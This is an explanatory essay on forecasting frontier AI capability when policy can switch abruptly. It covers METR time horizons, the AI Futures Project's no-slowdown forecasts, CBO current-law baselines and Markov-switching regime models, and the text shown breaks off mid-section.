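# Forecasting frontier AI when policy can change abruptly

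## What a policy regime is and how a switch differs from a trend

Forecasting frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what the most capable AI models will be able to do by a given date, and often also who will be able to use them. These models' abilities have grown fairly steadily for years, so many forecasters simply extend the trend. But a government can change a rule on chips, models or releases in a day and change it back within weeks. In June 2026, for example, the US government made Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models for just under three weeks. Forecasters could not have predicted the date of the withdrawal or the return by extending the trend in capabilities.

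A small error in a forecast growth rate makes the forecast gradually less accurate, but new data will correct it along the way. If a forecaster misses a rule change, the forecast stays right until the day the rule takes effect and may then be badly wrong at once. Averaging the possibilities does not help much. Suppose there are even odds that a new model will need a licence, and it will reach the public in March if it does not need one and a year later if it does. The average release date is in September, but the model would not be released then in either case.

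### Regimes, switches and breaks

A policy regime is the set of rules and enforcement habits that shapes how companies build, sell and use AI at a given time. Enforcement matters as much as the rules themselves, because a law constrains a company far less when officials ignore it than when they apply it strictly. A regime switch is an abrupt move from one regime to another.

In economic statistics, a structural break is a lasting change in the level or slope of a data series, whatever its cause. It can happen without a policy switch. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that several capability measures accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, which was a technical change, not a legal one. A policy switch also doesn't always cause a break, since a three-week ban may have no lasting effect on what the best models can do.

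The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that a switch happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate is a constant λ, the probability of a switch within time t is 1 − e^(−λt). For example, a hypothetical rate of 3% a month gives a probability of about 30% over a year. A constant rate also implies that the chance of a switch tomorrow does not depend on how long the current regime has lasted. This assumption is convenient, but elections, summits and accidents probably make a switch more likely in some months than in others.

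### One sum over the policy paths

An unconditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen, with all possible policies weighted by their probability. A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated condition holds. The law of total probability connects them. Call M a milestone, T a date, and a policy path one complete course of policy from now until T. If the paths exclude one another and together cover every possibility, then

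P(M by T) = Σ P(path) × P(M by T | path)

where the sum runs over all the paths. Take two paths, with invented numbers. Rules stay as they are with probability 0.7, and the milestone then has an 80% chance; rules tighten with probability 0.3, and the chance is then 40%. The unconditional forecast is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. One forecaster can publish 80% and another 68% without disagreeing about anything, if the first has assumed that the rules stay put.

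Timing complicates this, because tighter rules in the last week before T hardly matter. With one possible switch, arriving at a constant hazard rate λ, the sum becomes

P(M by T) = e^(−λT) × P(M by T | no switch) + ∫₀ᵀ λe^(−λs) × P(M by T | switch at s) ds

The first term covers the case in which no switch happens, and the integral adds up the cases in which it happens at each time s. If governments may later reverse the rule, the forecast also needs a probability for how long the rule lasts.

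This bookkeeping holds whatever numbers go in. The numbers are harder to check, because only one path happens and events test only the forecast made for that path. A conditional forecast also differs from an estimate of the policy's effect. If governments tighten rules because models have become alarmingly capable, learning that the rules have tightened should raise one's estimate of capability, even if the rules slow progress.

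Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make the usual case for conditional forecasts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They argue that officials have made little use of forecasts partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance does not help them judge whether a given action would change that chance. They recommend asking how timelines move under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. But an official choosing a policy needs to know its effect, and a conditional probability provides that only if the reasons for adopting the policy are not themselves related to the outcome.

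### Two measures of capability

The time horizon comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then run each model on the same tasks and fit a logistic curve, which in its standard form is

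p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p(t) is the chance of success on a task that a human completes in time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model has an even chance of success across such tasks on average, but not on every one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, from quite different starting levels.

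The second measure, Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Points don't convert into hours or money, but the index covers a wider range of abilities than software tasks and doesn't depend on timing human workers.

### Where the trends stood in November 2026

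METR published new results on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week. It also reports that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

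Measurement is difficult because the models have outgrown the tests. METR had already marked any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable on its previous task suite. The new suite has much longer tasks, but most of the human completion times are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test. METR also added tasks that call for judgment and that no program can score. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came closest, whereas every model had fallen clearly short a year earlier. There are still too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend.

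For forecasting, the slope of METR's time horizon trend matters more than its exact level, and it also seems to be the more certain of the two. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would move the date of any milestone by a little over four months, which is tolerable for many purposes. However, changing the tasks can shift the doubling time by more than 10%. When METR (2026) moved to a larger suite in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, so small differences between successive estimates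 are weak evidence that progress has changed.

Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A horizon that rises quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range can look like accelerating AI progress even when progress has not sped up.

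A harsher criticism is that benchmark-based horizons overstate the length of real work tasks that AI can complete. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. If both horizons grew at the benchmark's pace, the real-world horizon would lag by about a year and a half. Naam finds that the real-world horizon grew more slowly, so the lag is lengthening. This is a good reason not to read a one-week horizon as a week of an employee's job, though it does not refute the trend on tasks with checkable answers.

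In Epoch AI's data up to the summer of 2026, the frontier on the ECI rose linearly by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, held the record at 162.5. At METR's doubling time, 14 points a year is roughly four points per doubling of the time horizon, though the two trends are based on different models and periods.

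Progress at Anthropic appears to have been faster. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or near 3. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives some of METR's figures. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, METR put growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less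 tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

Whether this is a break in slope or a single jump depends on which models you count. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump followed by a return to the old rate, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Outsiders can check only part of this argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A forecaster could reasonably treat the doubling as likely for Anthropic but unproven for the field as a whole.

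### Speed, level and access

A regime switch can change how fast capability grows, set capability back once without changing the growth rate, or change who may use the models without changing their capability. Suppose the best model has a 40-hour horizon today and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. The table gives rough horizons a year later for the best model in existence and the best one open to the public.

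| Switch today | Best model in existence | Best public model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 400 hours | 400 hours |
| Growth rate halves | 130 hours | 130 hours |
| All development stops for three months, then resumes at the old rate | 230 hours | 230 hours |
| Government bars new releases | 400 hours | 40 hours |

After two years, the slower growth rate leaves the best model at a tenth of the level it would otherwise have reached, while the delay from the three-month stop is still exactly three months.

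METR's regular horizon series covers only public models. A ban on releases would therefore flatten the series just as a halt in research would, even though the laboratories would still be doing research. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between forecasts of capability, deployment (making a model available to users) and the transformation of society, and attribute some of the disagreement among experts to their forecasting different things.

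Once models do part of the research, rules on access to them can also affect the speed of progress. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates roughly what that requires. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods, so for methods alone to double the overall pace, they must improve two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two count equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must do four to nine times as much work. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, raises this to about ten times because easy discoveries run out, and calls the figure very uncertain. If it is even roughly right, a rule on who may use a model inside the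 company that built it would also affect how soon the next model arrives.

### Five ways to forecast across a switch

Forecasters have dealt with abrupt policy change in five main ways:

- A no-slowdown forecast assumes that only technical and economic limits hold progress back, and so fills in the sum for a single path.
- A Markov-switching model treats the policy regime as a hidden state that jumps at random, and takes the odds of each jump from past data.
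- Forecasters who rely on break detection do not try to predict a switch, and re-estimate the trend once the data show that something has changed.
- Scenario forecasters write out a few internally consistent paths for policy and make a separate forecast on each, often without attaching probabilities.
- Other researchers ask experts, forecasting platforms or prediction markets how likely a policy is, and how likely the milestone is with and without it.

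Much of the disagreement is about facts. Putting a probability on a switch assumes that policy is at least partly foreseeable, whereas break detection is most attractive if it is not. Extending a trend from one regime into the next assumes that the trend survives the change, and economists have argued for decades about when that holds. Forecasters also disagree about the size of the effects. A limit on chips slows progress only to the extent that computing power is the bottleneck, and developers may find ways around the limit. Release rules matter little to a forecast of what models can do, but they may matter more than the capability trend to a forecast of what people can use.

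## Forecasting progress on the assumption that nobody slows it

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, is the best-known producer of forecasts that assume no slowdown. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding early in 2027 and far surpasses human experts within about a year. It also maintains a quantitative model, and its members revise their forecasts every few months.

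### What the AI Futures Project decided to forecast

The AI Futures Project was unclear for a long time about whether its dates allowed for policy. In January 2026, its *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* described the overall figures as forecasts of "what will happen in the world", and the supplementary materials implied that the group had adjusted for slowdowns with non-technical causes. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had been assuming the opposite. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than trying to allow for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

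The simplest model in the August update shows what goes into such a forecast. Coding uplift, u, is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. If u − 1 doubles every d months, the time until uplift rises from u₀ to a target u* is

t = d × log₂((u* − 1) / (u₀ − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift (u) of 2, a target uplift of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months for u − 1. Reaching the target requires a 19-fold increase in u − 1, or about 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in spring 2028. The formula has no term for government action. The group's full model adds computing power, human labour and the effect of AI on the speed of AI research.

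The target in this calculation is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, makes human AI researchers dispensable too. The table gives median dates from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and from the November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), which also repeats Kokotajlo's August figure.

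| Forecast made in | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates moved more than the table shows, because the second milestone is harder than the first. The distributions around the medians are also very wide. In December 2025, Lifland gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2085.

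Policy played no part in these changes. By April, new models had kept up the fast growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to about one. In November the main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the group inferred that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

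The group stopped allowing for slowdowns in August, which could by itself have made its forecast dates earlier, but probably not by much. The group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter since April, and it had changed several other parts of the model at the same time.

### Why leave policy out

People who forecast AI have years of data on what models can do, but no comparable data for estimating the odds that the US or Chinese government will restrict development. If they mix a guess about politics into the forecast, readers who disagree with the guess can't remove it. For example, someone given only the 68% from the two-path example in the previous section couldn't adjust it for a different view of the politics without knowing the numbers used to calculate it.

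A no-slowdown forecast lets readers add their own view. Let F(T) be the forecast probability that a milestone M arrives by date T if nobody slows progress. A reader who thinks there is a probability q of a slowdown, which would delay the milestone by a length of time L, should believe that

P(M by T) = (1 − q) × F(T) + q × F(T − L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that forecasters who assume no slowdown give the milestone a 20% chance by the middle of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of that year. A reader who thinks there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that delays the milestone by six months would put the chance by the end of the year at 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38%.

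To apply the formula, a reader needs the whole distribution, since a median alone doesn't give F(T − L), and an estimate of how long a given policy would delay the milestone. Few readers can work out that delay, though the AI Futures Project now publishes estimates for some policies. The formula also uses the same probability of a slowdown, q, whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly. If alarming models provoke restrictions, q is highest when the milestone would otherwise come early, so the formula will tend to overestimate the probability of early dates.

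Guesswork is also a doubtful reason to leave policy out. The group concedes that only some of its model's parameters rest on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Between April and December 2025, improvements to the model moved its median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence did. Forecasters who accept guesses of that size about technology can't reject guesses about policy just because they are guesses. A better reason to leave policy out is that guesses about it depend on different evidence and expertise from guesses about technology, so it helps to keep the two separate.

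### Forecasts that defeat themselves

A published forecast can also change the policy it depends on. In November, Lifland and his co-authors concluded from their own dates that it was "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially. If governments and companies took this advice, a Superhuman AI Researcher would not arrive in 2027, and the forecast would have helped to prevent its arrival. Some powerful people read the group's work. Axios' *First look*, a July 2026 report on the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, mentions that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, though reading a scenario is far from changing a rule because of it.

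For an unconditional forecast, this creates a mathematical problem. Suppose again that the milestone has an 80% chance under present rules and 40% under tighter ones. Let F be the probability that forecasters publish, and q(F) the probability that governments tighten the rules after reading it. The forecast is accurate only if

F = 0.8 − 0.4 × q(F)

If q(F) = F/2, the solution is F = 2/3. Governments then tighten the rules with probability one third, and the milestone has a two-thirds chance, as forecast. But forecasters can find this number only if they know how governments will react.

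If governments react abruptly, there may be no forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose they tighten the rules if and only if the published forecast is 60% or higher. If forecasters publish a number in that range, the true chance is 40%, and if they publish a lower one, it is 80%, so any number they publish will be wrong. A no-slowdown forecast avoids this problem, because the chance under present rules is 80% whether or not governments keep those rules. Publishing it could still change the chance it estimates, since a forecast of rapid progress might attract investment that speeds progress up.

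### How AI 2027 has fared

The AI Futures Project compared events with the dated predictions in *AI 2027* and estimated, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, when the actual best was only 74.5%. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

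The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Across the 15 predictions, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so the graders averaged by category instead, which gave 65%. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's contribution to the speed of AI research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

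By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead estimated that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. In November the group revised its view of the worst-performing measure. If METR was right about Anthropic, AI was already speeding up research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later.

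In the scenario's section on mid-2026, the Chinese government consolidates the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The graders, who don't claim expertise on China, concluded that this had probably not happened, because they would have heard about it. The scenario was more accurate about the technical gap. It put Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the ECI suggested about four, though the graders thought the true gap might be larger. The scenario's biggest quantitative error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI.

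These misses are some evidence that the group is better at forecasting technology than politics, which supports its decision to leave policy out. But they are only two cases, and the 17% was a large error about technology. The group also graded its own work. Not all of its members had expected events to move as fast as in the scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one of them suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast case, so a pace somewhat below 100% is roughly what the group should have expected.

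### Budget forecasts under current law

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has worked under a similar condition for decades. By statute, its projections of federal revenue, spending and deficits leave out future changes in law. CBO also doesn't try to predict court rulings or unusual changes in how the administration applies the law (CBO, 2026). Leaving these out gives Congress a fixed baseline for estimating what a proposed bill would cost.

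When CBO revises its projections, CBO sorts the changes into legislative, economic and technical ones. Legislative changes come from new laws. Economic changes come from a new forecast of such things as growth, inflation and interest rates. Technical changes are everything else, for example when more people claim a benefit than the office expected. To judge its accuracy, CBO removes the legislative part:

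projection error = (old projection + estimated effect of later laws) − outcome

The remaining error is economic and technical, except that any mistake in estimating what the new laws would cost stays in.

In a 2019 evaluation of its projections since 1984, CBO found that the deficit error left after adjusting for new laws averaged 1% of GDP for the first full fiscal year after the projection and 2% four years later. For federal debt, which accumulates the errors of several years, the figures were 1.7% and 7.1%. So the rest of the forecast isn't easy even when policy is assumed. For 2024, CBO (2025) reported that it underestimated the deficit by 1.1% of GDP after the same adjustment.

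Later changes to policy have nevertheless caused more error in the projections than the economy has, and were the largest source of error in the office's review of 35 years of baselines, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections Shows Need for Congress* (2019). These changes also don't cancel out over time. In an evaluation covering 1984 to 2023, which removed the effects of new laws, CBO found that it had tended to overestimate deficits. But when Kardashyan and Crewe compared ten-year forecasts with actual deficits without removing those effects, the actual deficits were almost always larger. The horizons differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Congress usually adds to the deficit. Someone who used the baseline to predict the actual deficit would therefore have repeatedly underestimated it.

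In 2025 the administration raised tariffs without a new law. CBO had projected $76 billion in customs duties for the year, based on the tariffs in place that January, and the government collected $195 billion. CBO counts such administrative changes as errors because it often can't separate their effects from other causes. A rough separation is possible here, because the January projection overestimated the deficit by $101 billion with customs duties included and underestimated it by $13 billion without them. The second error is small only because CBO underestimated other revenue by $89 billion and spending by $102 billion, which nearly cancelled. Chip controls and orders to withdraw a model are usually administrative acts too, so AI forecasters are more likely to face this difficulty in separating causes than the simpler case of new legislation.

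In testimony published by the Mercatus Center, a critic calls the Congressional Budget Office's projections "accounting exercises" because the projected debt has no effect on the projected economy. A no-slowdown forecast omits a similar feedback, since it allows AI to become extremely capable without any government responding.

Current law is somewhere in the middle of the possible policies, so a new law can raise or lower the deficit. But the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible is, by definition, at one end of the range. If it is taken literally, every departure from it is a delay, so anyone who treats the forecast as a plain prediction will tend to expect AI milestones too early.

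### Readers who miss the condition

Many readers treat conditional forecasts as plain predictions. RealClearMarkets' *Congress Should Be Skeptical About CBO Projections* (2026) calls the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts "almost always wrong" and includes among its evidence the office's 6% underestimate of 2025 revenue. Customs duties accounted for more than a third of that gap, and the office does not try to predict new tariff policies.

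The AI Futures Project has had similar trouble. In January it complained that *The Guardian*, the *Daily Mirror* and others had implied it had once been confident that a milestone would come in 2027. Some had then reported a delay by comparing the year it had earlier thought most likely with its new median. Those journalists had missed the forecast's uncertainty, and readers who miss that will probably also miss a condition about policy. Lifland had worried about this from the start, and explained in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that *AI 2027* was given two endings partly so that people wouldn't think its authors more confident than they were.

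The group can reply that a forecast that included policy would get the same treatment, and that careful readers learn more from the conditional one. That is fair, but the group could do more to help less careful readers. The title of its November update ends "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", while the assumption of no slowdown appears in brackets in the text. Giving a rough unconditional number next to the conditional one would make the condition much harder to overlook.

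### Scoring the forecast after a slowdown

A more serious objection is that nobody can score a no-slowdown forecast once someone has slowed down. If 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters can point to some company or government that held progress back.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for AI models to improve more slowly, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since the summer. At the end of November, he announced that Anthropic was delaying a pretraining run by six weeks. Taken literally, the August condition no longer holds, because a leading company is not going as fast as it can. The November condition probably still holds, but people could disagree about what counts as "substantial".

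Forecasters could use CBO's method, which is to estimate the policy's effect, adjust the forecast for it and score the remaining error. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, puts the median delay from the six-week pause at two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. A delay that short can't account for a forecast being wrong by months. After a two-year international pause, however, the score would depend mostly on the pause's estimated effect, which the forecasters themselves might estimate. They would be more credible if they published such estimates before anyone knew how the forecast had turned out.

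Forecasters can also score intermediate predictions while the condition still holds. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. If the group has read METR's report correctly, that prediction failed within three months. A slowdown can't explain the error, because progress was faster than the model had predicted.

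### The policy already in the trend

A forecasting model that leaves out policy can still reflect the effects of past policy through its data. The December 2025 version of the group's model starts from METR's time horizon trend, and companies built the AI systems in that trend under the chip controls, release rules and safety policies of the time. If those rules slowed progress, the measured trend already includes the slowdown. For example, if they cut the growth rate by a tenth, a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would have been 3.24 months without them, and eight doublings would take 26 months instead of 29. Policy could also have sped up progress, for example if limits on chip exports left more chips for American companies.

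An extrapolated trend assumes that policy will keep affecting progress about as much as it did during the period the data cover. That makes it closer to the Congressional Budget Office's current-law baseline than to a forecast of the fastest technically feasible progress. Readers who adjust the trend for policy should count only changes from the rules of that period, because subtracting something for existing export controls would count those controls twice. If a government relaxed rules that had been slowing AI, progress could be faster than a forecast that was meant to describe the fastest feasible path.

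## Modelling the policy regime as a state that switches at random

A no-slowdown forecast covers only one policy path, so readers have to allow for the others themselves. To cover them all, a forecaster needs to know how likely each change of regime is and how long the new regime will last. A Markov-switching model gives both in a single table of probabilities. Economists have used these models since the late 1980s, mostly for recessions, so there is a long record of how well they forecast.

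### Hamilton's model of recessions

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, treated the growth of US gross national product (GNP) as the product of a hidden state. In its basic form the model is

y_t = μ(s_t) + u_t

Here y_t is growth in quarter t, s_t is the state (recession or expansion), μ is the average growth rate in that state, and u_t is everything else. Hamilton let u_t depend on its own values in the previous four quarters. The state follows a Markov chain, so the chance of each state next quarter depends only on the state this quarter. The transition matrix lists these chances.

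Using data from 1952 to 1984, Hamilton estimated that growth was −0.36% a quarter in recessions and 1.16% in expansions. The transition matrix was roughly as follows.

| | Recession next quarter | Expansion next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recession now | 0.755 | 0.245 |
| Expansion now | 0.095 | 0.905 |

If a regime continues each quarter with probability p, its hazard rate is a constant 1 − p per quarter. The regime lasts exactly k quarters with probability p^(k−1) × (1 − p), and 1/(1 − p) quarters on average. Recessions should therefore last about four quarters on average (1/0.245), and expansions between ten and eleven (1/0.095). The model also implies that the economy spends 0.095/(0.095 + 0.245) = 28% of its time in recession.

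Hamilton found that a typical recession leaves GNP permanently about 3% lower, even though growth returns to normal afterwards. The three-month halt to AI development considered earlier has the same kind of effect.

### One step of the filter

Since nobody observes the state, a forecaster has to infer it from the growth figures. The Hamilton filter does this by applying Bayes' rule to each new observation. Chauvet and Hamilton (2005), in *Dating Business Cycle Turning Points*, explain it with a simplified model that needs only a calculator. They start from the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which most American economists accept. Of the 229 quarters from 1947 to mid-2004, the NBER counted 45 as recession. Annualized growth in gross domestic product (GDP) averaged −1.2% in those quarters and 4.5% in the others, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points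 in both. A recession quarter was followed by another recession quarter 78% of the time, and an expansion quarter by another expansion quarter 95% of the time.

Suppose a forecaster has no other information and the new figure is −3%.

1. The prior probability of recession is 45/229, or about 0.20, which leaves 0.80 for expansion.
2. The likelihood of the new figure in each state is the height of a normal curve, e^(−(y−μ)²/2σ²)/(σ√(2π)), at y = −3. This comes to 0.100 for recession and 0.0115 for expansion.
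3. The updated probability of recession is 0.20 × 0.100 / (0.20 × 0.100 + 0.80 × 0.0115), or about 0.69.
4. For the next quarter, the probability of recession is 0.78 × 0.69 + 0.05 × 0.31, or about 0.55. Forecast growth is 0.55 × (−1.2) + 0.45 × 4.5, or about 1.4%.

The 0.55 then becomes the prior for the next observation. If growth is −3% again, the probability of recession rises to 0.91.

These probabilities depend on the assumed shape of the curves. When Chauvet and Hamilton replaced the normal curves with smoothed distributions of the actual growth rates, growth in a single quarter had to fall below −3.4% before recession became the more likely state. With those distributions, expansion would still be slightly more likely after the first −3% quarter in the example.

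Looking further ahead means applying the transition matrix repeatedly. If π is the long-run share of time in recession and P₀ the probability of being in one now, the probability h quarters from now is

P_h = π + (p_R + p_E − 1)^h × (P₀ − π)

where p_R and p_E are the probabilities of staying in recession and in expansion. With 0.78 and 0.95, the term in brackets is 0.73 and π is about 0.19. Someone who is certain that a recession is under way today should give it a 42% chance a year from now and 25% two years from now. Knowledge of the current regime is therefore worth a lot next quarter and very little after a few years, unless regimes last much longer than this.

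### How firm the estimates are

Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, refitted the model to revised figures for the same years and got estimates close to Hamilton's, but only from a particular set of starting values. Two other solutions fitted the data better. In both, the bad state was a steep fall in output that lasted little more than a quarter, too brief to match the usual meaning of a recession. When Boldin extended the data by two years, to 1986, the solution resembling Hamilton's disappeared. A model with three states (recession, normal growth and rapid growth) was more stable.

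Chauvet and Hamilton's simpler model, which leaves out the dependence on earlier quarters, worked better. When they estimated it from GDP growth alone, without the NBER's recession dates, the parameters were very close to those the dates imply. So there is good evidence that recessions are a distinct state, but a forecaster who didn't already know what recessions look like could easily have settled on a different pair of regimes.

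### Has US monetary policy switched?

The same method can model policy if the hidden state changes how officials behave. Many economists believe that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, became much tougher on inflation around 1980. Sims and Zha (2005), in *Were There Regime Switches in U.S. Monetary Policy?*, tested this on monthly data from 1959 to 2003 for six variables, including inflation, output and the Fed's interest rate. They compared models in which the Fed's rule for responding to the economy could switch, the private sector's behaviour could switch, both could, or only the size of the random shocks could.

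The model in which only the shocks switched fitted best. Its score was about 64 points higher than that of the best model with a changing policy rule, on a logarithmic scale where Sims and Zha note that 10 points imply extreme odds. The model with the changing rule had four regimes, three of which roughly matched periods when most observers think policy differed. But when Sims and Zha simulated 1961 to 1987 with the policy rule of the later Greenspan years, inflation still rose and fell almost exactly as it had in reality.

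Baele, Bekaert and colleagues disagree. In *Macroeconomic Regimes*, they used surveys of expected inflation and output, and found that policy was accommodating before 1980 and mostly tougher afterwards. Economists with more than forty years of monthly data can't agree on whether the most famous policy switch in their field took place, so a few years of AI data are unlikely to settle how much a new rule changed progress.

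The transition probabilities in the four-regime model also look doubtful. The Greenspan regime has a 0.963 probability of continuing from one month to the next, which implies that it lasts 27 months on average and has only about a 1% chance of lasting ten years. Yet Sims and Zha's own estimates show it in place almost without interruption from the late 1980s, so a constant hazard rate fits its history badly.

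Still, Sims and Zha found that models in which an old regime could never return fitted the data particularly poorly. They concluded that economists should model how and when policy shifts, rather than treat a policy change as a single permanent event.

### When people expect the next switch

There is also a logical case for this. Davig and Leeper (2007), in *Generalizing the Taylor Principle*, point out that if a regime has changed once, people know that it can change again, and will act accordingly. In their model, the central bank alternates between a strict regime, which raises interest rates by more than any rise in inflation, and a lax one, which raises them by less. What people expect next quarter under the strict regime is an average:

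expected inflation = p × (inflation if the strict regime continues) + (1 − p) × (inflation if the lax one returns)

Expected inflation affects prices today, so the prospect of the lax regime affects the economy even while the strict one is in force. When each regime lasts five years on average, Davig and Leeper find that inflation is 9–15% more volatile under the strict regime than if everyone thought that regime was permanent. Even if the lax regime lasts only six months on average, inflation in normal times can be more volatile by 20% or more when the lax regime is very lax.

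AI developers can also anticipate policy changes. A company that expects limits on chip purchases next year might buy more chips now, and one that expects a ban on releases might release a model early. Progress under the current rules would then depend partly on how likely developers think new rules are, and a forecaster who estimated a separate growth rate for each regime would miss this.

### Transition probabilities that respond to events

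Hamilton's transition probabilities are constant. *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence* (Lam, 1997) instead lets the chance of a switch depend on how long the regime has lasted, and finds that expansions become less likely to end the longer they last, while contractions become more likely to end. The chance that a government reverses an AI rule might likewise be highest in the rule's first weeks, before companies have adapted to it, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models, which lasted under three weeks, is only one case.

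Economists can also tie the chance of a switch to things they observe. *Business cycle durations* (1998) uses leading indicators, which are figures that tend to move before the economy does, to forecast the transition probabilities. The usual formula is logistic, which keeps the result between 0 and 1:

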